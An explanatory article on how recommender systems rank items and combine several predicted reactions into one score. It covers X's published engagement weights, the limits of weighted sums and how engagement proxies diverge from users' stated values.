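# How recommender systems combine user preferences, and where their objectives depart from what users say they value

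## What does a recommender system do, and what does it know about its users?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user. The items may be posts in a social media feed, videos, songs, films, news articles or products in an online shop. Unlike a search engine, it doesn't need a query, so its operator can show almost anything rather than only items that fit a search term. Most large systems predict how a user will react to each available item and put the items with the best predicted reactions first.

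Amazon built the first widely known recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Social media companies adopted the technique later, mostly in the 2010s. Twitter, now X, kept a largely chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) until 2016. The order of a feed matters because people don't have time to see every post. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so in practice the order also determined which posts they missed.

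### The path of one request

A platform may hold billions of items, and its most accurate prediction models are too slow to run on all of them while a user waits for a page to load. Recommenders therefore work in stages, starting with fast, rough methods and ending with slower, more accurate ones. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper on a large industrial system, gives typical sizes for three stages. The first picks thousands of candidates from a catalog of billions, the second cuts them to hundreds with fast scoring, and the third ranks those that remain using much more detail about the user and each candidate.

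X is a convenient example because it publishes much of the code behind its main "For You" feed. In the version that X released in May 2026, the software first loads the user's recent activity (likes, replies, reposts and so on) and the list of accounts the user follows. It then collects candidate posts from two places: a store of recent posts by the followed accounts, and the rest of X. To search the rest of X, a model turns the user's history into a long list of numbers and each post into another list of the same length, then picks the posts whose lists are most similar to the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts that contain a muted word.

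The compute-heavy model runs only after this step. It is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, and for each remaining post it estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it or follow its author. It also predicts unwelcome reactions, such as muting the author or reporting the post. X's documentation lists fifteen reactions. The larger release of August 2026 seems to contain more. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted blog walk-through of that code, counts about sixty. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for unwelcome reactions, and adds up the results to get the post's ranking score.

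Sorting by that score alone would often give a poor feed. X's model scores each post separately, so one prolific author could take the top ten places. The last steps therefore work on the list as a whole. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author (on JOPR's reading, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%), adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and keeps the highest-scoring posts. It then checks these again for spam, violence and similar problems before inserting ads. JOPR reports that X keeps 50 posts after scoring and shows 35, with the other 15 as spares to replace any that the last check removes.

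Other platforms make similar corrections. Instagram's Explore page penalizes successive posts by the same author, and YouTube has experimented with capping the number of similar videos in any stretch of the list, according to *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022). The final re-ordering can also serve commercial aims. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, lists monetization, diversity and fairness among the purposes of this step.

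Facebook's feed has a similar structure. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and followed Pages. A lightweight model selects about 500 of them, and further models predict the user's reactions to those posts and produce the scores. Thorburn and his co-authors found the same basic structure at all the major news and social media recommenders for which public information existed. Outsiders still don't know everything about these systems, even X's. Business Standard reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X has kept private the models that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

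### Learning from other users

A recommender system predicts a person's reaction to a post they haven't seen by looking at what similar people did with similar posts. The classic method, collaborative filtering, judges similarity purely by behavior. Amazon's early version amounted to "customers who bought this also bought that". A later version, matrix factorization, became famous through the Netflix Prize, a contest that began in 2006 and offered a million dollars for the best improvement on Netflix's own predictions. It starts with a table of reactions, with a row for each user and a column for each video. Most of the cells are empty. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives a toy example in which videos differ in only two qualities, funny and informative. Each video gets a 1 or a 0 for each quality, and each user gets a 1 or a 0 for caring about it. The predicted reaction is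 then (cares about funny × is funny) + (cares about informative × is informative). For a user who cares about both, the prediction is 2 (a heart) for a video that is both and 1 (a thumbs-up) for a video that is only funny. The algorithm receives only the filled cells. Without being told what the qualities are, it searches for numbers that would reproduce those reactions, then uses the numbers to fill in the blanks.

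Real systems use hundreds or thousands of such dimensions, along with other information. Meta says that Facebook's ranking draws on thousands of signals, which feed more than 100 prediction models. Its published examples include the time of day, the phone's battery level, how long a user spends reading comments and how often the user interacts with each friend. Age, sex and location help most when a user is new and the system has little other data. After that, the system relies mainly on the user's behavior, which can reveal demographic information that nobody collected. Some Netflix customers complained that the pictures advertising films seemed to match their race, and the company answered that it does not ask for anyone's race. Both can be true, because viewing history partly reflects social background.

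Despite all this data, the predictions about any one person are weak. The Knight essay put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are much better at finding posts that will appeal to many people or to a particular niche.

### Implicit and explicit feedback

Most of the data a recommender learns from is implicit feedback, meaning behavior that the system treats as a sign of preference, such as a click, a pause in scrolling, forty seconds spent watching a video or a share. The industry calls this recorded behavior engagement. Explicit feedback is an answer a user gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a survey response or a tap on "not interested".

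Likes and comments are borderline cases, but it makes more sense to group them with behavior than with stated preferences. Meta classes likes, comments and shares as explicit signals and viewing as an implicit one. But people may like a friend's post to please the friend, or comment on a stranger's post to argue with it, and in neither case are they saying what they would like to see more of.

Behavioral data is plentiful because users produce it without extra effort. Every post they are shown leaves a record, including the ones they ignore. By the Knight essay's arithmetic, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves records on more than half a million videos. The data that Netflix released for its contest held 100 million ratings by half a million customers, or about 200 each. Part of the difference is that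 films are longer than TikTok clips, but a rating also requires the viewer to stop, form a judgment and press a button for little immediate benefit. A survey interrupts whatever the person opened the app to do.

Data on user behavior is abundant but hard to interpret. People pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, so a click on the first post partly reflects where the system placed it, and engineers have to separate that effect from the user's interest. A lack of reaction is also ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the post or enjoyed it and moved on.

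Platforms have changed the feedback they rely on. In the 2000s Netflix tried to predict star ratings. YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click until 2012, when the spread of clickbait thumbnails led it to switch to expected watch time. Around 2010 Facebook ordered posts by a formula its engineers wrote by hand. It later turned to machine-learned predictions of likes, comments and other reactions, and in 2018 it built these into a measure called "meaningful social interactions". By 2021 YouTube listed survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes as signals alongside clicks and watch time.

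### Three problems of aggregation

"Preference aggregation" can refer to three different tasks, and an answer to one of them may be no help with the others.

Recommender systems most routinely combine several signals from one user about one item. Suppose a model predicts that a user has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, and will look at it for nine seconds. The system needs a single number to sort posts by, so it combines these predictions into a ranking score.

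Combining the different things one person wants is harder. Somebody may open an app to be amused, to hear from friends and to find out what happened in an election. Stray, Halevy and colleagues, in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), point out that entertaining material may meet a short-term need where informative material would bring a longer-term benefit. A better formula for adding up likes and viewing time does not solve this, because both may be measuring amusement.

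Finally, different people's wants can conflict. Personalization gives everyone a separate feed, but it doesn't remove these conflicts, because what one person sees and does affects others. Platforms know this. Facebook, for example, predicts how many further comments a post will attract if the user comments on it, and how likely the user's reaction is to encourage a Page's owner to post more. Stray and colleagues give the example of free expression and safety, where letting users say anything they like may make other users feel threatened. Creators, the platform itself and people who never use it also have interests at stake. Collaborative filtering doesn't settle such conflicts, because it uses the behavior of millions of people only to predict what one person will do, without weighing one person's interests against another's.

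### What people do, what they say and what they would endorse

The word "preference" is ambiguous, even for one person and one item. A man who is up past midnight might watch all six minutes of a video of two strangers arguing, then wish he had gone to bed. His revealed preference, what his behavior suggests he wants, is for the video, and a system that measures watch time will count it as a success. His stated preference, what he says he wants when asked, is for fewer videos like it.

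His reflective preference is what he would endorse after informed thought, and nobody can observe it directly. He might conclude that these arguments are a waste of his evenings, or that watching six minutes of them after a hard day did him no harm and he regretted it mostly because he was tired. What he says is often better evidence of his reflective preference than what he watched, but it can be wrong, because people answer surveys in a hurry, misremember, and sometimes describe the person they would like to be.

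Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared X's behavior-driven ranking with the stated values of 715 users. The researchers surveyed the users about their personal values and then examined their feeds. Posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts in line with them.

Platforms have no good way to rank posts directly by their larger goals, such as contented users or advertising revenue, because nobody can measure how a single post affects those goals. They therefore rank by a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. They usually choose engagement, a measure of user behavior that is available immediately and for every post.

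Retention, meaning whether users come back over days or months, is closer to what a subscription service needs, but it is slow to measure. Stray and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommender designs had difficulty with such long-term outcomes. To learn whether a change in the ranking affects retention, a company can run an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns live users to the old or new version and then compares the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance is an effect of the change. The comparison covers only the outcomes the company measured, so a test that tracks visits and viewing time doesn't show whether users were glad they visited or watched.

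## What can a person want from one item, and can those wants be added up?

A viewer may want a video about baking bread to be funny, teach her to bake, get the oven temperature right and be worth sending to her sister. The video can do well on one of these counts and badly on the others. To place it in a feed, a recommender has to combine them all into one ranking score, usually by adding them.

### Values of items, lists and lives

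Stray and colleagues compiled about thirty values relevant to recommender systems. They merged four earlier lists, one of them from a BBC research project on users, and revised the combined list after consulting about 40 people from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. The list includes usefulness, well-being, knowledge, connection and diversity.

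The paper also suggests ways to measure most of these values: satisfaction surveys for usefulness, news quizzes for knowledge, and a questionnaire for connection, with statements such as "I can talk about my problems with my friends". But many of these measures describe a person's life over weeks or months, while a ranking score needs a figure for each item.

Some values, such as enjoyment, are fairly easy to attribute to a single item. Accuracy is also a property of the item, although the user often can't judge it. Variety depends on what else the person has seen, so a tenth cat video adds less than the first even if it is just as good. Whether time was well spent depends on what else the person could have done with it.

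Kolluri, Su and their co-authors had to sort values in this way when they built *Alexandria* (2025), a browser extension that re-orders a user's feed on X. They pooled 145 values from six lists, including the one by Stray and his co-authors. They dropped values that concern the platform rather than a post (such as control over one's recommender), values that nobody could recognize in a single post (such as diversity of content), and values that come down to individual taste. That left 111. They then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts, which left 78. Merging keeps the list manageable and helps avoid double counting, since a sum counts a quality twice if two labels measure the same quality.

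### Learning the combination from overall ratings

Travel and film sites have long asked customers to rate several aspects of one item. TripAdvisor asks about a hotel's service, cleanliness and value for money, and Yahoo Movies collected separate ratings for story, acting, visuals and direction. A multi-criteria recommender uses these ratings to predict how much a person will like an item overall. *New Recommendation Techniques for Multicriteria Rating Systems* (Adomavicius and Kwon, 2007) proposed two general strategies for making this prediction, and much of the later work builds on them.

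Nilashi, Jannach and colleagues (2014), in *Clustering- and regression-based multi-criteria collaborative filtering with incremental updates*, show with a small example why the extra ratings help. Two travelers have rated some hotels from 1 to 5:

| Traveler and hotel | Overall | Service | Value | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First traveler, hotel 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| First traveler, hotel 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
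| First traveler, hotel 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second traveler, hotel 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Second traveler, hotel 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The first traveler's overall rating follows value for money, while the second traveler's follows service. A recommender that used only overall ratings would treat their tastes as identical and offer hotel 3 to the second traveler, even though its service is poor.

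One of the two strategies compares users on every criterion instead of only on the overall rating. The other is closer to what feeds do, and it has three steps. The system first treats each criterion as a separate prediction problem and estimates, by ordinary collaborative filtering, what rating the traveler would give the hotel for service, for value and for rooms. It then learns from past ratings a function that joins the criteria, in the simplest case

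overall = w₁ × service + w₂ × value + w₃ × rooms + c,

where the weights w and the constant c are the numbers that best reproduce the overall ratings people gave. Finally it puts the predicted criterion ratings into the function. On Yahoo Movies data this did better than a conventional recommender that used only overall ratings.

Adomavicius and Kwon fitted one such function per item, so everyone who rated a hotel shared its weights. That works poorly for the two travelers above, who care about different things. Jannach and others later added a function for each user and blended the two predictions. Nilashi and colleagues instead fitted functions to groups of similar users, because many people rate too few hotels to have reliable weights of their own. They also had to handle criterion ratings that rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which criterion drives the overall rating.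 *Multicriteria Recommendation System by Leveraging Predefined, Implicit, and Undefined Criteria* (2026) adds criteria that its software extracts from written reviews, but it still uses the same basic method of predicting a rating for each criterion and then learning a function to combine them.

All of this relies on the overall rating, which lets the system work out how much service mattered to the traveler. Users of a social media feed don't give each post an overall rating, and likes and viewing time are poor substitutes, so the weights have to come from somewhere else.

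### Letting users set the weights

In Alexandria they come from the user. The extension collects about 70 posts from the user's "For You" feed, and a language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 on every value the user has chosen, according to whether the post expresses it not at all, weakly or strongly. The user sets a weight between −1 and 1 for each value. The score of post i is then

sᵢ = Σᵥ rᵢᵥ wᵥ,

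where rᵢᵥ is the model's rating of the post on value v and wᵥ is the user's weight for that value. In a check on 12 of the values, the model agreed with human raters 81% of the time on whether a value was present.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sum with 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. Posts are rated from 0 to 6 on each value. Suppose a user gives tradition a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25. A post that expresses security as strongly as possible scores 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so it ranks below a post rated 2 for tradition, which scores 2, and few people who move a slider to 0.25 are likely to intend that.

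The researchers tested whether users could see the effect of the weights. In the first experiment, 141 people compared pairs of feeds built from the posts in their own "For You" timelines, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed several did so 61.5% of the time. The researchers think that several values at once are harder to keep in mind. Combining values may also make each one's effect harder to see, since a feed of twenty posts that serves five values has less room for each. Recognizing a feed also doesn't show that a person likes it.

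The weight people give a value depends on which other values they can choose. In Kolluri and his co-authors' work on Alexandria, people who saw "Equality" in a single short list of values gave it an average weight of 0.50. Among people with the full library, the average was 0.07, possibly because they could choose narrower values such as "Tolerance" or "Care, compassion, empathy" instead. A weight of 0.50 therefore doesn't measure how much someone cares about equality in general.

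### When adding is legitimate

A person's wants can be added up only if the value of getting more of one does not depend on how much they get of another. If e is enjoyment and l is learning, the total value must have the form V(e, l) = f(e) + g(l). Raising enjoyment from 0.2 to 0.6 then adds f(0.6) − f(0.2), however much the viewer learns.

Decision theorists call this condition additive independence and test for it with gambles. Gambles suit recommenders because a recommender works with predicted chances. Suppose one video has a 50% chance of being both funny and informative to a user, and a 50% chance of being neither. Another has a 50% chance of being only funny and a 50% chance of being only informative. Each video is as likely to be funny as the other, and as likely to be informative, so an additive rule must rate them equally. Someone who likes jokes and facts separately may well value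 them equally too. But a teacher who needs a clip to explain photosynthesis, and needs it to be funny so that her pupils keep watching, will prefer the first video because only a clip with both qualities is useful to her.

Accuracy is a worse problem for a weighted sum because it can determine whether another quality is good or bad. Clear, memorable presentation makes a video of medical advice better if the advice is right and worse if it is wrong. A sum with a positive weight on clarity gives the false video credit for being clear. A larger weight on accuracy pushes false videos down the list, but the sum still ranks the clearer of two equally false videos higher.

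How much a person values a quality can also depend on the kind of item. In a forum post about scoring films, *Evaluating Multiple Metrics (where not all are required)*, the writer asks whether *Schindler's List* would be a better film with jokes throughout. Jahanbakhsh and her co-authors accept that linear weights miss such preferences. For instance, a user might want posts that express caring and concern for society's security only when the posts are political. They kept the weighted sum because it is easy to interpret and common in industry.

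The smallest fix is to add an interaction term, so that V = e + l + k × e × l. If k is positive, enjoyment and learning reinforce each other. If k is negative, having one makes the other matter less, and if k is zero, the formula reduces to the plain sum. Two dimensions require only one extra number, but 19 values would require 171, one for each pair, and few users would set that many additional sliders.

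### A balanced item that no weights put first

Weighted sums have another limit, which appears even when the scores themselves are perfectly accurate. Take three videos with scores for enjoyment and learning:

- A: (1, 0), very enjoyable, teaches nothing
- B: (0, 1), very instructive, no fun at all
- C: (0.45, 0.45), moderately good at both

Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 does not change the order, and C then scores 0.45 whatever the weights are. A's score equals the weight on enjoyment and B's equals the weight on learning. One of those must be at least 0.5, so C never comes first. With equal weights, which seem the natural choice for a person who cares about both, C comes last. It comes second only when one of the weights is below 0.45.

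But a person could reasonably want C. She may have time for only one video and want some of each, or she may know that she would stop watching B after a minute, before learning anything.

Neither of the other two videos is better than C all round. One item dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of items that no other item dominates, and here it contains all three videos. A fourth video at (0.4, 0.4) would not be on it, because C would dominate it. A weighted sum with positive weights always ranks an item from the Pareto front first, but some items on the front may not come first under any choice of positive weights.

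On a graph of enjoyment against learning, the straight line from A to B passes through (0.5, 0.5), and C lies just below it, in a dent in the front. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a statistics paper, explains that points with equal weighted sums form a straight line, which can't touch the bottom of a dent. Changing the weights only tilts the line, so none of them can put C first. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), an engineering design paper, also finds that trying more weights does not solve the problem. If C were at (0.55, 0.55), above the line, equal weights would put it first.

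A preference for C could also come from diminishing returns, where the first bit of learning is worth more than the last, so it doesn't prove that enjoyment and learning interact. For example, if the system takes the square root of each score before adding, A and B still get 1 each, while C gets 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.34. This rule is still additive, because the value of a gain in enjoyment doesn't depend on learning, but it is not a weighted sum of the original scores.

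The case for C is also weaker for a whole feed than for a single video. If there are plenty of videos like A and B, a feed that alternates between them averages 0.5 on each dimension, which beats a feed made entirely of Cs. But a weighted sum won't produce that alternation on its own. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it ranks every video like A above every video like B, so the mixing has to happen in the later step that works on the whole list.

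### Thresholds, strict priority and products

Other rules treat the three videos differently.

| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | A and B tie |
| Sum with weights 0.7 (enjoyment) and 0.3 (learning) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 | A |
| Learning of at least 0.3, then most enjoyment | out | 0 | 0.45 | C |
| Most enjoyment, learning only to break ties | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | A |
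| Enjoyment × learning | 0 | 0 | 0.2025 | C |
| Smallest worst shortfall from (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | C |

A minimum threshold suits a quality whose lack nothing else should offset, such as the accuracy of medical advice. Thresholds can also select items in the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, as *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) notes. But it is hard to decide where to set them. A threshold of 0.3 selects C, while 0.5 selects B, and an item that falls just short is excluded however good it is otherwise. If the thresholds are too high, nothing passes.

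Under strict priority, the more important value always determines the order, however small the difference. C comes second whichever value has priority. Jahanbakhsh and her co-authors considered and rejected this rule because Schwartz argues that the trade-offs among all of a person's values represent that person better than a strict order does. The rule would also almost never let the second value affect the order, because predicted scores hardly ever tie exactly.

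Multiplying the two scores rewards balance, sometimes far too much. A dreary video at (0.1, 0.1) scores 0.01 and ranks above both A and B, which score 0. The rule therefore works badly for someone who wants to watch pure comedy after work. Some items on the front also can't come first under this rule. If A moves to (0.9, 0.3) and B to (0.3, 0.9), C can't come first even if the system raises the two scores to different powers before multiplying them.

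The last rule in the table, the Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) rule, measures how far each item falls short of an ideal on each dimension and picks the item whose largest shortfall is smallest. With suitable weights on the shortfalls, it can reach any point on a front of any shape, and it still puts C first after A and B have moved. But someone has to specify the ideal. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for software that balances several goals, had to estimate the ideal as it went along because the true one was unknown. The rule also gives no credit for excellence on one dimension if another is weak. It rates (0.45, 0.45) and (0.45, 1) as equal, although the second dominates the first.

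The choice among these rules is partly a claim about what the user wants. If a user wants a minimum level of accuracy, or wants to learn something from every video, no set of weights in a sum can express that.

### Values that resist comparison

All of these rules except strict priority and a bare threshold assume that some amount of enjoyment can make up for some amount of learning, or at least that the two share a scale. One objection is that some values have no common scale. On this view, the question of how many jokes are worth a message from an old friend has no answer. One argument for this view imagines a woman who has no preference between her friend's message and a good report on an election. If she valued them equally, she should prefer a slightly better-written report to the message. Often she would still have no preference, which suggests that the original two were not equal even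 though neither was better, and a single score for each item cannot represent that.

The usual reply is that any ranking compares them anyway, because only one post can be at the top of the screen. Even a chronological feed puts the message above or below the report, depending on when each was posted. Leaving a value out of the formula gives it a weight of zero. Stray and his co-authors similarly conclude that there is no purely "bottom up" way to make trade-offs, so whoever builds the system must choose what counts as overall value.

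The reply shows that someone has to decide, but not that the decision reflects a fact about what the two posts are worth. If friendship and news have no common scale, there is no correct way to weigh them against each other, and more data about the woman will not reveal one. That strengthens the case for letting her set the weights herself, even though sliders are a clumsy way to do it.

A recommender can also avoid some comparisons between values. It needs no exchange rate to discard dominated items, which another item beats on every value that matters. *Preference Modeling by Exploiting Latent Components of Ratings* (2017) describes an earlier multi-criteria system that selected candidates with "skyline queries", a database technique for finding the undominated items (the Pareto front). This helps less as the number of values grows, because with 78 values nearly every post is better than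 its rivals on at least one. Stray and his co-authors discuss another option, splitting the feed into channels for different purposes, such as learning the guitar or getting support from friends. The system then has to compare guitar lessons only with other guitar lessons, and the user decides which channel to open.

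## How do large platforms turn predicted reactions into one score?

Without overall ratings to learn from, most large platforms choose the exchange rates between reactions themselves. A model predicts how likely the user is to react to a post in each of several ways, and the ranking score is

score = Σₖ wₖ × pₖ,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is the weight the company gives that action.

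The formula can be read as a points system. If a like earns 0.5 points and a reply 13.5, the score is the average number of points the post would earn if the system showed it to many users like this one. This holds even if the same people tend to like and reply, because the average total is always the sum of the averages for each action. The formula gives every reply the same 13.5 points, whether it thanks or insults the author.

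The probabilities also have to be accurate in absolute terms. A model that doubled every reply probability would still rank posts correctly by their chance of a reply, but the error would have the same effect on the sum as doubling the weight on replies.

### One network, many predictions

Platforms usually train one network to predict every reaction, because training a separate model for each would be slow and would work badly for rare ones. Very few people report a post, for example, so a model trained only on reports would have little data. Most of the network is shared and turns the user's history and the post into a common set of numbers. A small output layer for each reaction, called a head, then converts those numbers into a probability. The shared part learns from millions of likes who is interested in what, which also helps the head that predicts reports.

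The training data are records of posts that users saw, each marked for every action with a 1 if the user took it and a 0 if not. Training reduces the total error Σₖ λₖ × errorₖ, where λₖ sets how much the error in predicting action k counts. These training weights are separate from the ranking weights wₖ, so a company can give an action a large training weight and a ranking weight of zero.

YouTube published an influential design of this kind in 2019, in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, by Zhao and colleagues. Its network predicted both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. Using the same shared layers for every prediction can reduce accuracy when the outcomes conflict, since the features that predict a click may be poor at predicting a like. YouTube's engineers therefore put several smaller networks, called experts, in the shared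 part, so that the model could learn a different mix of them for each prediction. To get one score, they raised each prediction to a hand-tuned power and multiplied the results. This ranks videos in the same order as a weighted sum of the predictions' logarithms, with the powers as weights.

### The weights X has published

Twitter released its recommendation code on March 31, 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter kept the formula's weights in a file separate from the code because it adjusted them often, and it had already updated that file once by the time he wrote.

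In Twitter's published weights, a like counted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the tweet's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. By the published weights, a reply was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, mistakenly values it at 27 retweets.

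X's later releases contained more code but, for a while, no usable weights. In *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer of the University of St. Gallen examined the September 2025 version, about 615,000 lines, by tracing each decision back from the finished feed. They found 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of 0.0. The real values came from a configuration system outside the release, so outsiders could see which reactions X predicted but not how much each one counted toward a post's score. X could also set different weights for different groups of users in an experiment, and the code had an option, off by default, to vary the weights randomly by user and day.

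X published a rewritten system, built around a version of its Grok language model, in January 2026. Its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to publish updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The documentation for the May update gives the formula and lists the predicted actions but omits the values of the weights. X published those values in August, in a release that Business Standard described as 10 to 15 times larger than the one before.

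The table compares the main weights of 2023 with those of August 2026. The 2026 figures come from a copy of the configuration file in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the marketing agency Foreground Digital. They agree with the rounded figures that Business Insider took from the code, which Hutchinson reports in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026).

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
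|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Following the author | none | 4 |
| Copying the post's link | none | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | none | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74, as negative feedback | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | no separate weight | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Only the ratios between the weights matter. The weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like to 10 times, and the weight of a report fell from 738 times to 468 times.

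The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report or like a post, not the number of reports or likes the post has already received. As JOPR explains, people were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 when the August weights appeared and announce that one report cancels 468 likes. According to a comment in X's code, the weights also reflect how often people perform an action, as well as how much X values it. Suppose that a typical post has a 3% chance of a like and a 0.05% chance that the viewer copies its link. The like then contributes 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 to the score, while the copied link contributes 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01, even though it has the largest positive weight.

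The ratio of 468 means that a 0.1% chance of a report lowers the score as much as a 46.8% chance of a like raises it.

Viewing time can add more to a post's score than likes or replies, despite its small weight. For a post with a 4% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and nine seconds of expected viewing, the August weights give 0.02 for the like, 0.025 for the reply and 0.036 for the viewing time. JOPR cautions that this is arithmetic on the coefficients, and that how X's model scales its predictions also affects the result.

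### Two posts under different weights

Consider two posts that compete for the same place in someone's feed. Post P is a photo of a friend's new dog. The model gives it a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post Q is a provocative claim about local politics, with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. With the 2023 weights,

P = 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185

Q = 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.415

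Q scores much higher than P, although the user is five times as likely to like P. If the model also predicts a 0.1% chance that the user will report Q, the formula subtracts 369 × 0.001 = 0.369 from Q's score, which leaves it at 0.046, well below P's.

The same predictions give different results under other weights:

| Weights | P | Q | Q with a 0.1% chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.185 | 0.415 | 0.046 |
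| 2023, but with a reply weight of 1 | 0.060 | 0.040 | −0.329 |
| August 2026 | 0.100 | 0.160 | −0.074 |
| August 2026, author and viewer follow each other | 0.250 | 0.610 | 0.376 |

With a like weight of 0.5 and no reports, the dog post ranks first when the reply weight is below 2, and the argument post ranks first when it is above 2. The company can reverse the order by changing that weight, even though nothing about the user has changed.

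The order in this example also depends on predicting rare events. Under the 2023 weights, Q falls behind P once its chance of a report exceeds 0.23 / 369, or about 1 in 1,600. Under the August 2026 weights, the threshold is about 1 in 3,900, so a model has to distinguish a 1 in 3,000 chance from a 1 in 5,000 chance to order the pair correctly. Few users have reported enough posts to show which of those chances is closer to their own.

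The last row of the table reflects a real change at X. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a boost for posts between people who follow each other. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes his reason, which was that replies had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". The August code adds 15 to the reply weight, making it 20, when the author and viewer follow each other and the post is not a reply or repost. This is probably the boost Bier announced. It raises a post's score a lot if the viewer is likely to reply and very little otherwise. In the example, it helps the dog post less than the argument, and it puts Q first even with the risk of a report. X wanted a friendlier place, but the boost rewards predicted replies, and the formula can't separate friendly replies from hostile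 ones.

### Adjustments after the sum

X then changes the scores in several ways that its weights don't show. In the August 2026 version, which JOPR describes, if a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, the software compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, so that it ranks below every post with a better balance. Without this step, X's discount for posts from strangers would move a post with a negative score up, because X multiplies those posts' scores by 0.75, which would change −0.074 to −0.056.

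The same 0.75 applies to replies and reposts by accounts the user follows, but not to their original posts. X can also lift one post to about 15th place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. Another step drops posts that are too similar to others on the list. It balances variety against score, and its setting currently favors score.

Some of these adjustments are large compared with the differences between posts. With the August weights and no reports, Q scores 0.16 and P scores 0.10. If Q is a stranger's post, its score drops to 0.12. If it's also the second post by that stranger in the list, it keeps only 62.5% of that, or 0.075, which puts it below P.

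### X's turn toward reading time

In October 2026 Musk announced two further changes, a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will spend viewing a post and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. X did not disclose how much weight the new predictions get relative to likes and replies (Tom's Guide, *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*). The announcement also did not make clear whether all users had the new models yet (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*).

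The two models may favor different posts. Rewarding viewing time favors long posts, while rewarding completion favors short ones, because almost everyone finishes a two-line post. The retrieval model also runs before the system scores any posts. A post it doesn't retrieve can't appear, however high its weighted sum would have been, and X's table of weights doesn't show this effect.

Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of such predictions from the 2023 formula. He argued that ranking by involuntary signals, such as pausing while scrolling, promotes trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. By August 2026 X was counting seconds of viewing, and the October change improves that prediction. The argument for counting reading time is that it credits careful explanations that people read in full but don't bother to like. Both arguments can be right about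 different posts, but the formula treats those posts alike. With the announcement, Musk posted a chart of the total seconds users spend on X and said the figure was reaching new highs almost every day.

### Facebook's five points for anger

In 2016, Facebook added five reactions alongside the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, its ranking counted each of them as five likes, according to internal documents described by Merrill and Oremus of the Washington Post in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021). Posts that drew many of these reactions tended to keep people on Facebook.

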